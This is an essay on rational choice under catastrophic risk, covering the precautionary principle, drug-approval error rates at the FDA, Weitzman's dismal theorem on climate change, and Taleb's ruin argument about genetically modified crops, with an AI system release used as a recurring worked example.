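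In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson maintained that he could answer each objection. He argued that the decision-maker need not know how likely or desirable the outcomes are, as long as they can in principle be ranked. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihoods but not for values. Peterson also suggested that a similar theorem would hold for incomparable values once someone had worked out how such values should guide choice, but Boyer-Kassem doubted this.

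Stewart then produced such a theorem. He assumes only that a person finds some of her options acceptable to choose, not that she can rank them all. Someone torn between patriotism and pacifism may find both enlisting and refusing acceptable without thinking them equally good. Stewart also allows for pairs of events whose likelihoods nobody can compare, which covers cases where people have only a range of probabilities.

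In his version of the weaker rule, an option is unacceptable if the alternative is sufficiently less likely to end in a comparable catastrophe. His continuity condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, including a catastrophe, the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. The rule makes that option unacceptable, so it contradicts the condition.

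This answers the claim that the conflict depends on exact offsets or complete rankings. But it also makes the theorem look less like a discovery about rationality, because a defender who thinks that no benefit ever justifies a sufficiently large increase in the chance of catastrophe will deny that any such pair exists. Boyer-Kassem had already made a similar point in his rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). In his view, Peterson's theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and a person who rejects the trade-off is "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to".

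He seems right about the logic. But the defender now has to refuse every such trade, however large the benefit, and Stefánsson considers that view too implausible to deserve serious discussion. He points out that people cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill even though a car might kill them. The defender could answer that the weaker rule lets her ignore this risk because it is negligible. She would still have to explain what to do about risks that are small but not negligible.

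### Other premises to reject

A defender can also deny that Peterson's formula captures precaution. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team that can try to repair a leaking nuclear plant by either of two methods. Suppose one method has a 10% chance of killing the team, from a single cause. The other will kill them if any of five devices explodes. Each device has a 4% chance of exploding, and at most one can explode, so the total risk is 20%. Peterson's formal rule compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option, so it favours the second method (4% against 10%), even though that method is twice as likely to kill the team.

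Stefánsson replies that the five explosions have the same result, so the team should treat them as one outcome. Boyer-Kassem answers that the results might differ slightly, and nobody has explained which slightly different results to combine. Stefánsson therefore recommends the rule only for cases with one possible catastrophe per option. Those cases are enough for his purpose, because if a broader principle implies the rule in those cases, a problem with the rule is also a problem for the principle.

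The defender could instead limit precaution to situations where nobody can compare likelihoods at all. Stefánsson accepts that his results do not apply to such choices, so they do not count against using maximin at the lake. But the rule of preferring the option with the less likely catastrophe does not help there either. Stefánsson also doubts that people are ever that ignorant.

Peterson himself proposes keeping precaution as a guide to belief. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he wants policymakers to prefer false alarms to missed dangers and to consider the views of all experts. Critics object that people who systematically discount reassuring evidence will form a distorted picture of the world.

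Stewart suggests a two-stage rule. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one of the probabilities she takes seriously. She then applies maxmin expected utility to those options. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe from releasing now is between 0.5% and 0.7%, while the chance after waiting is still 0.3%. Releasing now is best at 0.5% and waiting is best at 0.7%, but never releasing is not best at any probability in the range, so the developer discards it. The lowest expected utility is 30 for releasing now and 40 for waiting, so the developer waits.

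Some people will find the first stage too severe. A developer might have three designs. The first is worth 50 if one group of experts is right and 10 if a second group is right. The second design is worth 10 in the first case and 50 in the second, and the third is worth 20 in both. Whatever the probability that each group is right, one of the first two designs has an expected value of at least 30, so the developer must discard the third, even though it is the only one that guarantees 20. Stewart acknowledges the general worry that a large gain in security should be worth some sacrifice elsewhere.

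### A cap on the chance of catastrophe

A decision-maker can also cap the chance of catastrophe and choose the option with the highest expected value among those within the cap. With a cap of 0.4%, the developer in the release example cannot release now. Waiting has the higher expected value of the two remaining options, so he waits and gives up 10 in expected value. Lawmakers could write such a cap into rules for AI systems or reactors without first agreeing on how bad the catastrophe would be.

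The cap gives awkward results for estimates close to it, though. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.41%, releasing the system is worth 59, but the cap forbids it. Suppose further testing would lower the chance to 0.39%, a reduction worth 2 in expected value. The developer should still give up almost 61 through delay to get it, because otherwise he cannot release the system at all. Once he is below the cap, he would give up at most 2 for another reduction of the same size. A developer whose estimate is 0.41% also has a strong incentive to look for more favourable assumptions.

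The decision-maker also needs a rule for cases where every option exceeds the cap, which might happen if withholding a system left people exposed to another danger.

Stefánsson analyzes a precautionary rule with a threshold of this kind. The rule avoids the problem with transitivity but creates another when a regulator makes many decisions. Suppose ten developers each apply to release a system with a 0.39% chance of catastrophe, and the risks are independent. Each application meets the cap, but together the systems have about a 3.8% chance of at least one catastrophe, so a regulator who applied the same cap to the whole set would reject it. Stefánsson's example is farm chemicals, where the regulator could avoid the conflict only by considering together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval.

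She could divide a total allowance among the applicants, but she would need to know how many there will be. She could also adjust the cap from case to case, although Stefánsson doubts that a cap flexible enough to avoid every conflict would still give practical guidance.

### Giving more weight to the worst results

Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, has no such sudden jumps. As in the lake example, a cautious person might weight each improvement on the worst result by p² instead of p, the probability of doing at least that well. For the release decision, treating the figures as utilities, this gives:

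Release now: −9,900 + 0.995² × 10,000 = 0.25

Wait, then release: −9,930 + 0.997² × 10,000 ≈ 10.1

Never releasing is still worth 0. Waiting is now the best option, whereas releasing immediately had the highest expected value. For small risks, squaring roughly doubles the weight of the catastrophe, so a chance of 0.5% counts as almost 1%, the earlier break-even probability. Reducing the chance from 0.41% to 0.39% is worth about 4, up from 2, and the developer would give up about the same amount for the next reduction.

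Buchak's theory still allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the risk. She therefore avoids Peterson's contradictions by rejecting his precautionary rules. Some defenders of precaution will think she has given up too much, but she sees it as an advantage that her theory takes the downsides of precautions into account.

The main objection is that rational choice requires maximizing expected utility. Buchak answers with a choice of career. Law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. Music has the higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. But if a chance of success p is given the weight p², law is worth about 0.98 and music 0.1. Buchak thinks either choice can be reasonable, because a person has one life and must decide how much a chance of something excellent matters compared with near certainty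 of something good, and the utilities and probabilities alone do not settle this.

A common argument for expected utility is that people who follow it can expect to do better in the long run. Buchak agrees that attitudes to risk matter less when someone repeats a gamble many times, because the average result becomes nearly certain. Suppose the developer faces a thousand independent releases and could continue after a catastrophe. If he applies the same weighting to the whole series, releasing every system now is worth about 38 per system and waiting is worth about 30, so he should release them all now.

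But if the developer considers each system separately, he will wait every time, and so follow a policy he thinks is worse. Critics of departures from expected utility object to this kind of inconsistency over a series of choices. Buchak replies that people should evaluate whole sequences of choices rather than each choice separately. That seems reasonable, but the developer then needs some idea of how many releases lie ahead. He also can't count on results averaging out if a catastrophe would end all later releases.

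It is also unclear how cautious the weighting should be. With p³ in place of p², releasing now is worth about −49 and waiting about −20, so the developer should never release the system. Buchak accepts that a wide range of weightings is reasonable and has little hope that people will agree on one, but she sets limits. For instance, she thinks it would be unreasonable to turn down music school with a 98% chance of success. When someone decides on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, she recommends giving bad results as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. A regulator who follows this advice has to know where reasonable caution ends. If p² is the limit, the regulator should make the developer wait, but if p³ is still reasonable, the regulator should not allow the release at all.

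## Drug approval: putting a price on each kind of error

Drug regulation is the longest-running system designed to limit mistaken approvals. Companies in the United States have had to submit new drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1938. Because the agency makes the same kind of decision for every new drug, researchers can estimate how much harm each kind of error does and compare their estimates with the agency's decisions.

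### How a trial limits each error

In a confirmatory trial, researchers give the new drug to one randomly chosen group and a placebo or the existing treatment to another. They start from the hypothesis that the drug does not work. A false positive therefore leads to the approval of a useless drug, whereas for a chemical presumed harmless it leads to a delay. Approving a useless drug is a mistake because patients who take it still suffer its side effects.

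A useless drug sometimes looks effective by luck. The *significance level* is the highest chance of this that the regulator accepts, usually 2.5%. (The more familiar 5% also counts flukes in which the drug looks harmful.) Adding patients to the trial does not change this limit, but it raises the chance that an effective drug passes.

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average, and patients' readings vary with a standard deviation of 16.

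| Patients in each group | Useless drugs that pass | Effective drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 1,005 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 1,345 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 10% | 24% |

With 500 patients in each group, the researchers would miss the effect about half the time. They can reduce this error by recruiting more patients, which takes time and money. The regulator can also reduce it by being willing to accept more useless drugs. Researchers usually recruit enough patients for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) points out that the conventional figures came from other industries, especially manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has quite different consequences.

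The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on how many of the candidates work, not only on the significance level. In an example from *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) with a 5% significance level, 20% of the positive results are false if one candidate in five works, and 36% are false if one in ten works.

### From thalidomide to a single trial

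Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the maker had not shown that the drug was safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) describes the hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver held from 1959 on expensive new drugs that did little good. Congress would probably not have acted without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, but the manufacturer had distributed it to some doctors for experimental use.

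Although a safety disaster led to the 1962 amendments, their main new requirement was that makers prove a drug was effective, not only safe. The amendments also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical testing.

The FDA came to expect two successful trials. This makes false positives much rarer, because a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one trial has about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing both. But an effective drug also has to pass twice. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only 64% of effective drugs pass both.

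In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as a blood count, while further trials test whether patients benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked at published descriptions of this and similar programmes and found no sign that the FDA used a different statistical threshold for them.

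The FDA went further in February 2026, when Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Makary was the agency's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. They estimated that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They also argued that laboratory evidence about how a drug works now provides much of the assurance that a second trial once did, and that two badly designed trials may give false confidence. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency then issued draft guidance that broadens the circumstances in which it expects a single trial to be enough.

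Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The legal scholar Patricia Zettler told STAT that critics already thought the FDA relied on single trials too often. Single trials supported most cancer drug approvals even before the change, so the new default will probably matter most for other diseases, some of them much less deadly.

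### What each error costs patients

Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what significance level would do patients the least harm. They assume that a correct decision costs nothing and that each error costs something for every patient with the disease:

- Approving a useless drug costs c₁ per patient, the harm from side effects.
- Rejecting an effective drug costs c₂ per patient, the harm from the disease under existing treatment.

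The trial itself also does harm. If the drug is useless, the n patients who receive it suffer its side effects. If it is effective, each extra patient delays its arrival for everyone, and the model treats a trial with 1,000 patients in each group as losing 4% of what the drug is worth. For a disease with N patients and equal chances that the drug is useless or effective, the expected cost is

½ × (αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½ × (βNc₂ + 0.00004 × nNc₂),

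where α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails. Montazerhodjat and Lo then found the trial size and significance level that make this total smallest.

They took the harms from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010, which weights each condition from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia is weighted 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. For each disease, they added the deaths to the weighted years of disability and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same method applied to the side effects of medical treatment gave c₁ = 0.07, which they used for every drug.

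| Disease | Harm per patient (c₂) | Patients in each group | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

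These results come from the break-even formula used in the release example. The regulator should approve a drug once the probability that it works exceeds c₁ / (c₁ + c₂). For pancreatic cancer, this threshold is 0.07 / 0.78, or about 9%, because missing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58%.

A single threshold can therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. For 20 of the 25 diseases in the study, the calculated optimal level is above the conventional 2.5%, and for the other five it is below. At the conventional level, patients with deadly diseases lose effective drugs in exchange for protection that is worth little to them. Patients with milder diseases get slightly less protection from useless drugs than is optimal, though larger trials would help them more than a stricter threshold alone.

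Caution does a lot of harm when the drugs are for the deadliest disease. If there were 1,000 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of them effective, and each trial had 1,027 patients per group, a regulator using the conventional 2.5% significance level would approve about 12 useless drugs and reject 96 effective ones. At 27.9%, it would approve 139 useless drugs and reject only 6 effective ones. Weighted by the harm per patient, the errors add up to 69 at 2.5% and 14 at 27.9%. A regulator who keeps to 2.5% here acts as if approving a useless drug were almost five times as bad as rejecting an effective one. Some regulators may believe that, but they would have to justify it to patients.

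### How far to trust the optimal levels

The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one candidate in ten works, the best significance level for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size falls from 27.9% to between 8% and 9%. If half of them work but the side effects are five times as harmful, as they may be for a toxic cancer drug, it falls to about 12%. Both are still well above the conventional 2.5%, so the conclusion that the conventional level is too strict for this disease seems fairly secure.

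Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the assumed chance that a drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best significance level to 51.2%. At that level, the regulator would approve a drug even if the patients taking it did very slightly worse than those not taking it. This follows from their assumptions, since a drug with that result would still have about a 9% chance of working, but running such a trial seems to serve little purpose.

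The chance that a candidate works may also depend on the threshold. Suppose a trial costs a company $100 million and an approved drug would earn it $1 billion. With a significance level of 27.9%, the company could expect to earn $279 million by testing a drug it knows is useless, so companies would have good reason to submit many more useless drugs.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends setting the level at about a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval, or 2.5% in this example. A profit-seeking company runs the trial only if it thinks approval is at least 10% likely. The chance that the drug is useless and still passes is at most 2.5%, so no more than a quarter of approved drugs should be useless. This is a strong objection to very high thresholds, although a regulator could weaken the incentive by withholding part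 of the profit until later trials confirm the benefit.

The idea of weighing the two errors is more than 60 years old, but according to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024), drug developers did not use it until recently. One difficulty is deciding whose view of each error's harm should count. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives estimate the harm of both errors and that the FDA make the final decision. The same statistical rule can't suit all patients. As *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* notes, people with a serious illness and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty in return for earlier access, while those with a milder illness may prefer to wait.

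### What delay has cost

Peltzman tried to measure what Americans lost through the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he fitted a model, based mainly on the number of prescriptions sold, to data from the earlier years. The model predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

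He then estimated how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs than the drugs would have cost them. From this he subtracted the money that the amendments had saved buyers on ineffective drugs. He reasoned that if many drugs were ineffective, their market share would fall as doctors and patients learned that they did not work. But drugs introduced just before 1962 had an average market share of about 8% both one year and four years after their introduction, so he concluded that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs. He put the cost of the amendments to consumers at $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions, but warned against taking the figures too literally.

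Critics of the FDA called the slowdown a "drug lag". If something other than the law had caused it, such as a shortage of promising discoveries, other countries would probably have seen a similar decline. Peltzman cites data from the pharmacologist William Wardell showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This supports Peltzman's explanation, though the comparison cannot rule out other differences between the two countries.

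The method for measuring waste is more doubtful. Many illnesses get better by themselves, so doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Reason magazine, in its summary of Peltzman's larger study, expected the FDA to reject the premise that consumers can judge whether drugs work.

Peltzman checked his result against expert opinion. Of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 that the American Medical Association had evaluated, he classed 16 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 drugs from 1964 to 1970. Even on these figures, waste offset only about a third of the benefit from the earlier drugs, so the law still imposed a net loss. But his 1973 article does not cover safety, so it cannot show that the whole law did more harm than good. Some of the law's benefit would have come from preventing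 another thalidomide.

The political scientist David Seidman described policymakers' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", because the vaccines improved both health and the wider economy. This shows how much people can lose when a product that works is delayed, but regulators had to decide before anyone knew how well these vaccines would perform in general use.

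### An approval that went wrong

The painkiller Vioxx is an example of the opposite error, approving a drug that does serious harm. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, promoted it as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Since the trial had no placebo group, Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart. In 2004, a trial with a placebo found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it.

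The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increased risks seen in trials to the number of people who had taken the drug. Merck disputed the estimate, which is uncertain because patients outside the trials may have taken different doses for different lengths of time.

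Vioxx did relieve pain, so a stricter significance level for effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Larger and longer safety trials might have, or the FDA could have required a placebo-controlled study of heart attacks as soon as the first warning appeared. Both would have taken time, but patients already had other painkillers, so they would have lost little by waiting, as in the calculation for milder diseases.

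### Victims nobody can name

A common explanation for excessive caution is that people can see the victims of a bad approval but not the victims of a delay. Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that an official who approves another thalidomide will be on the front page of every newspaper. If he rejects a drug that would have saved thousands of lives, the people who die will not know it could have saved them, and their families will not blame him. Even an official who wants to save as many lives as possible therefore has a personal reason to ask for another trial.

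Peltzman noticed something similar in hospitals, which at first bought far fewer of the new drugs introduced before 1962 than other buyers did but almost caught up within four years. He suggested that large institutions might avoid risk because a wrong decision affects many patients and is "widely publicized", though slow committees could also explain the delay.

In the calculation for pancreatic cancer, suppose the regulator notices only a tenth of the harm from rejecting effective drugs. The two errors then look about equally bad, and the best significance level for a trial of the same size falls from 27.9% to about 8%. A regulator who noticed only about a fiftieth of the harm would choose 2.5%. Regulators can therefore be much too strict even if they honestly weigh all the harm they see from both errors. This isn't evidence that FDA officials reason this way, and the 2.5% convention did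 not come from weighing the deaths.

Vioxx complicates the argument. Thalidomide caused unusual malformations that doctors could trace to the drug, but a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other. Nobody could say which patients would have stayed healthy without the drug, so its victims were statistical too. And the victims of delay are sometimes visible, as in 1988, when AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

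Companies that want approval also pressure regulators, which may offset part of the bias. If Steel is right about the historical record, regulators of environmental hazards have more often acted too late than too soon. This may be partly because they usually had to prove harm before restricting a product, while a drug company must prove that its drug is safe and effective before selling it.

### Why the calculation works for drugs

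Drug regulators can estimate how much harm each kind of error does because they have three advantages. First, they can observe the same treatment in thousands of patients and make similar decisions about many drugs, so error rates are actual frequencies and good decisions can make up for bad ones. Second, they can measure the results, since deaths and disabilities are recorded whether a drug works or not. Third, the harm from a bad drug falls mostly on the people who take it, so the total is limited and largely stops growing when the maker withdraws the drug. People who propose similar approval rules for AI systems cannot assume they will have all three advantages.

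The last condition does not always hold, even for medicines. Thalidomide harmed children whose mothers had taken it, and a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. The formula can include such effects, but only if the regulator counts people who were not in the trial when estimating c₁ and c₂.

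## Climate change and modified crops: when rare disasters dominate the average

The harm from a bad drug is usually limited, but some dangers have no obvious limit. If the harm grows as fast as its probability shrinks, the average harm depends mostly on disasters that nobody has seen.

### Averages that never settle

Suppose a hazard causes a loss of 1 with a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 with a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each doubling of the loss is half as likely, so every possible loss adds the same amount to the average:

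½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum has no limit. An analyst who ignores losses above about a thousand gets an expected loss of 5.5. Including losses up to about a million raises it to 10.5, and including losses up to about a billion raises it to 15.5. She can't learn from experience where to stop, because even a thousand observations have only about an 11% chance of including a loss above 8,000. If each loss were instead a quarter as likely as the one half its size, the average would be 1.5, and losses above a thousand would contribute less than 0.002 of it.

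A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than exponentially. Both hazards have fat tails, but only the first has no finite average. Fat tails are common in practice. For example, between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in American share prices was 50.3% and the largest monthly fall was 26.4% (Phillips-Robins 2022, *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*). If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the extremes would have been around 16% and 15%.

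### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that climate change might resemble the first hazard. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called a "dismal theorem" from three main assumptions:

- As people's consumption (all the goods and services they use) falls towards zero, the value of one more unit rises without limit.
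- Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
- Nothing known in advance limits the damage.

If outcomes followed a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of extreme losses would fall faster than their severity grew, and the average would be finite. But an estimated spread may be too small, and allowing for this error fattens the tail. With ten observations, the probability of a result at least five standard deviations below the average rises from 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 3,700. Further out, the probability falls only as a power of the size of the disaster, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to keep the average finite. Weitzman concluded that there is no upper limit to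 what people should give up today for one extra unit of guaranteed consumption in the future.

He called this a "generalized precautionary principle". It follows from expected utility alone, without the aversion to unknown probabilities that some people would have in the dying lake case.

Weitzman started from 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Averaging their results, he put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5%. He then added the warming from gases that thawing soils would release, which gave a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over roughly two centuries. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" but thought their crudeness was a reason to worry more, because uncertainty about the probabilities raises the estimated chance of extreme outcomes.

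Weitzman didn't think society should spend everything it has on the climate. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption that depends on λ, a measure of how much people would pay to avoid death. If λ is 100, a person would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for 1% more consumption, which is roughly how people behave when their own lives are at stake. For civilization, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. With his utility function, a society should give up as much as qλ / (1 + qλ) of its consumption to remove a probability q of its own destruction.

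| Value of λ | To remove a 0.5% chance | To remove a 0.005% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 33% |

The recommended sacrifice therefore depends heavily on λ, the number people know least about. It also depends on how much harm they think extreme warming would do. Suppose two formulas put the loss at 3% of consumption for 3°C of warming. Most economists used the kind that has the square of the temperature in a denominator, while Weitzman preferred one that has it in an exponent. Both give a loss of about 8% at 5°C, but at 20°C the first gives 58% and the second 74%, and no data can show which is right.

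### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose own models recommended modest emissions cuts at first and steeper ones later, agreed that rare events can matter a great deal but thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that an asteroid might destroy all life on Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If consumption near zero is infinitely bad, people should pay this even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰, which seems absurd. The example counts against the infinite version of the theorem but not the version with a floor, in which a small enough probability justifies only a small sacrifice.

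He also suggested an upper limit on warming of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on ice cores covering 400,000 years. The cores show carbon dioxide and temperature rising together. Since warming also releases carbon dioxide, this relationship exaggerates the effect of the gas on temperature and so gives an upper limit. Nordhaus cites a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that a limit of this kind makes the expected loss finite. But Weitzman had already argued that any such limit only replaces an infinite expected loss with a large one, whose size depends on where the limit is set. Warming of 12°C could also be enough to end civilization, so limiting the temperature does not limit the harm.

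Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He calculated that even with a somewhat fatter tail than this, the theorem would hold only if an extra unit of consumption became at least 16 times as valuable whenever consumption halved. Economists usually assume about four times. This is useful evidence about ordinary disasters, but a worldwide climate disaster could be much worse, because each of these countries could trade with a world that had not collapsed.

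Perhaps his best objection is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no measure could prevent the very worst outcome, that outcome gives no reason to choose one measure over another. An analyst needs to know both how large the risk is and how much a policy reduces it. But with λ at 1,000, even reducing the chance of catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4% would be worth about half of all consumption.

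The two economists also disagreed about how to combine the 22 studies. Nordhaus argued that averaging their extreme values exaggerates the uncertainty, just as averaging a poll of ten people with a poll of ten thousand would. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that the studies were not like repeated polls because they used different models. He added that the figures would still disturb him if the chance of warming above 6.4°C were 2% instead of 5%. Scientists have since narrowed the range. According to Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave 5°C in 2021 as the upper end of its "very likely" range, though with less confidence than in the lower end.

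Dethier thinks Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities an economist should count. Both accept that nobody knows how unlikely a collapse of civilization is. Nordhaus took this as a reason to leave it out of the calculation, and Weitzman as a reason to include it. Weitzman's position seems stronger, since leaving an outcome out amounts to assigning it a probability of zero, and nobody has justified that number.

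Rare outcomes can deserve serious attention even when the possible losses are finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely", meaning a probability of 5% or less. He points out that car crashes and early deaths are just as unlikely in any given year, and people insure against them.

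### Pascal's wager

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, compares Weitzman's reasoning with Blaise Pascal's argument for trying to believe in God. Pascal thought an infinite reward made the effort worthwhile, however small the chance that God exists. One objection is that a person who goes out for a hamburger instead of going to church also has some chance of ending up a believer. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so both choices have the same expected value.

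Climate policy faces the same problem if disasters count as infinite losses. High emissions might destroy civilization, but deep cuts could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. If both disasters are infinitely bad, both policies have an infinite expected loss, and we can't rank them by expected value. Rendall replies that even human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. Probabilities then matter, and there are good physical reasons to think that high emissions are more dangerous than low ones.

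He also argues that people should sometimes act on a theory they think is probably false. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that your house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think there is a 60% chance that the first is right and a 40% chance that the second is. Insurance costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 to you after a fire. It is worth $50 on the first adviser's figure, but $230 on the weighted average of the two, so you should buy it.

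Nordhaus feared that people who accepted the dismal theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about endless possible disasters. Rendall would avoid this by limiting strict precaution to the few threats, such as climate change and nuclear war, where people understand how disaster could happen and have good reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other. This seems sensible for old dangers, but it is less helpful for a new technology, because people may not yet understand how it could go wrong.

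### Ruin and repetition

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and his co-authors Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam made a different argument for precaution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They accept ordinary risk management for harms that stay local, but would forbid any action that risks "ruin", meaning global and irreversible harm, unless its safety is nearly certain. They think genetically modified crops carry this risk because the crops can spread across the world and interact with ecosystems in ways nobody can predict.

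They also argue that a small chance of ruin doesn't stay small when people take it repeatedly. If each exposure has a 0.1% chance of ruin and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 exposures is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After 5,000 exposures, the chance of disaster is more than 99%. This is the difficulty a regulator faces when she approves many farm chemicals one at a time, except that here a single disaster ends everything.

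Expected value can account for some of this. If a disaster would destroy all later benefits, those benefits belong in the estimated loss. But suppose someone is offered 1,000 gambles in a row, each with a 99.9% chance of making the world 1% better and a 0.1% chance of destroying it. Each gamble raises the expected value by about 0.9%, so someone who goes by expected value would take them all. That would mean a 63% chance of losing everything and a 37% chance of a world about 21,000 times as good. Many people would refuse, and to justify refusing they would need a precautionary rule or a utility function that levels off.

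The arithmetic also assumes that each exposure brings a new and equal risk. If people learn from experience and the risk halves each time, starting from 0.1%, the total never exceeds 0.2%. And if 0.1% is the chance that the whole technique is dangerous, a thousand releases do not raise the risk to 63%, because they all share that one uncertainty. The argument is strong for independent gambles, but modified crops share methods, and breeders can learn from earlier crops.

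### Modified crops and Golden Rice

Farmers have grown modified crops commercially since the mid-1990s. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. They found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though they noted that long-term changes are hard to assess. Weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides were a serious problem for farmers.

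This record is reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about the risk of ruin. If the chance of a global disaster were 0.1% a year, there would still be a 97% chance of seeing none in 30 years. For the rarest harms, people have to rely on what they know about how a disaster could happen.

Weitzman thought modified crops much less worrying than climate change. He argued that evolution has already produced countless combinations of genes, so a plant with traits that suit farmers is unlikely to outcompete wild plants that have survived natural selection. Taleb and his co-authors answer that changes in nature are small and arise in one place at a time, while companies can introduce the same large change everywhere.

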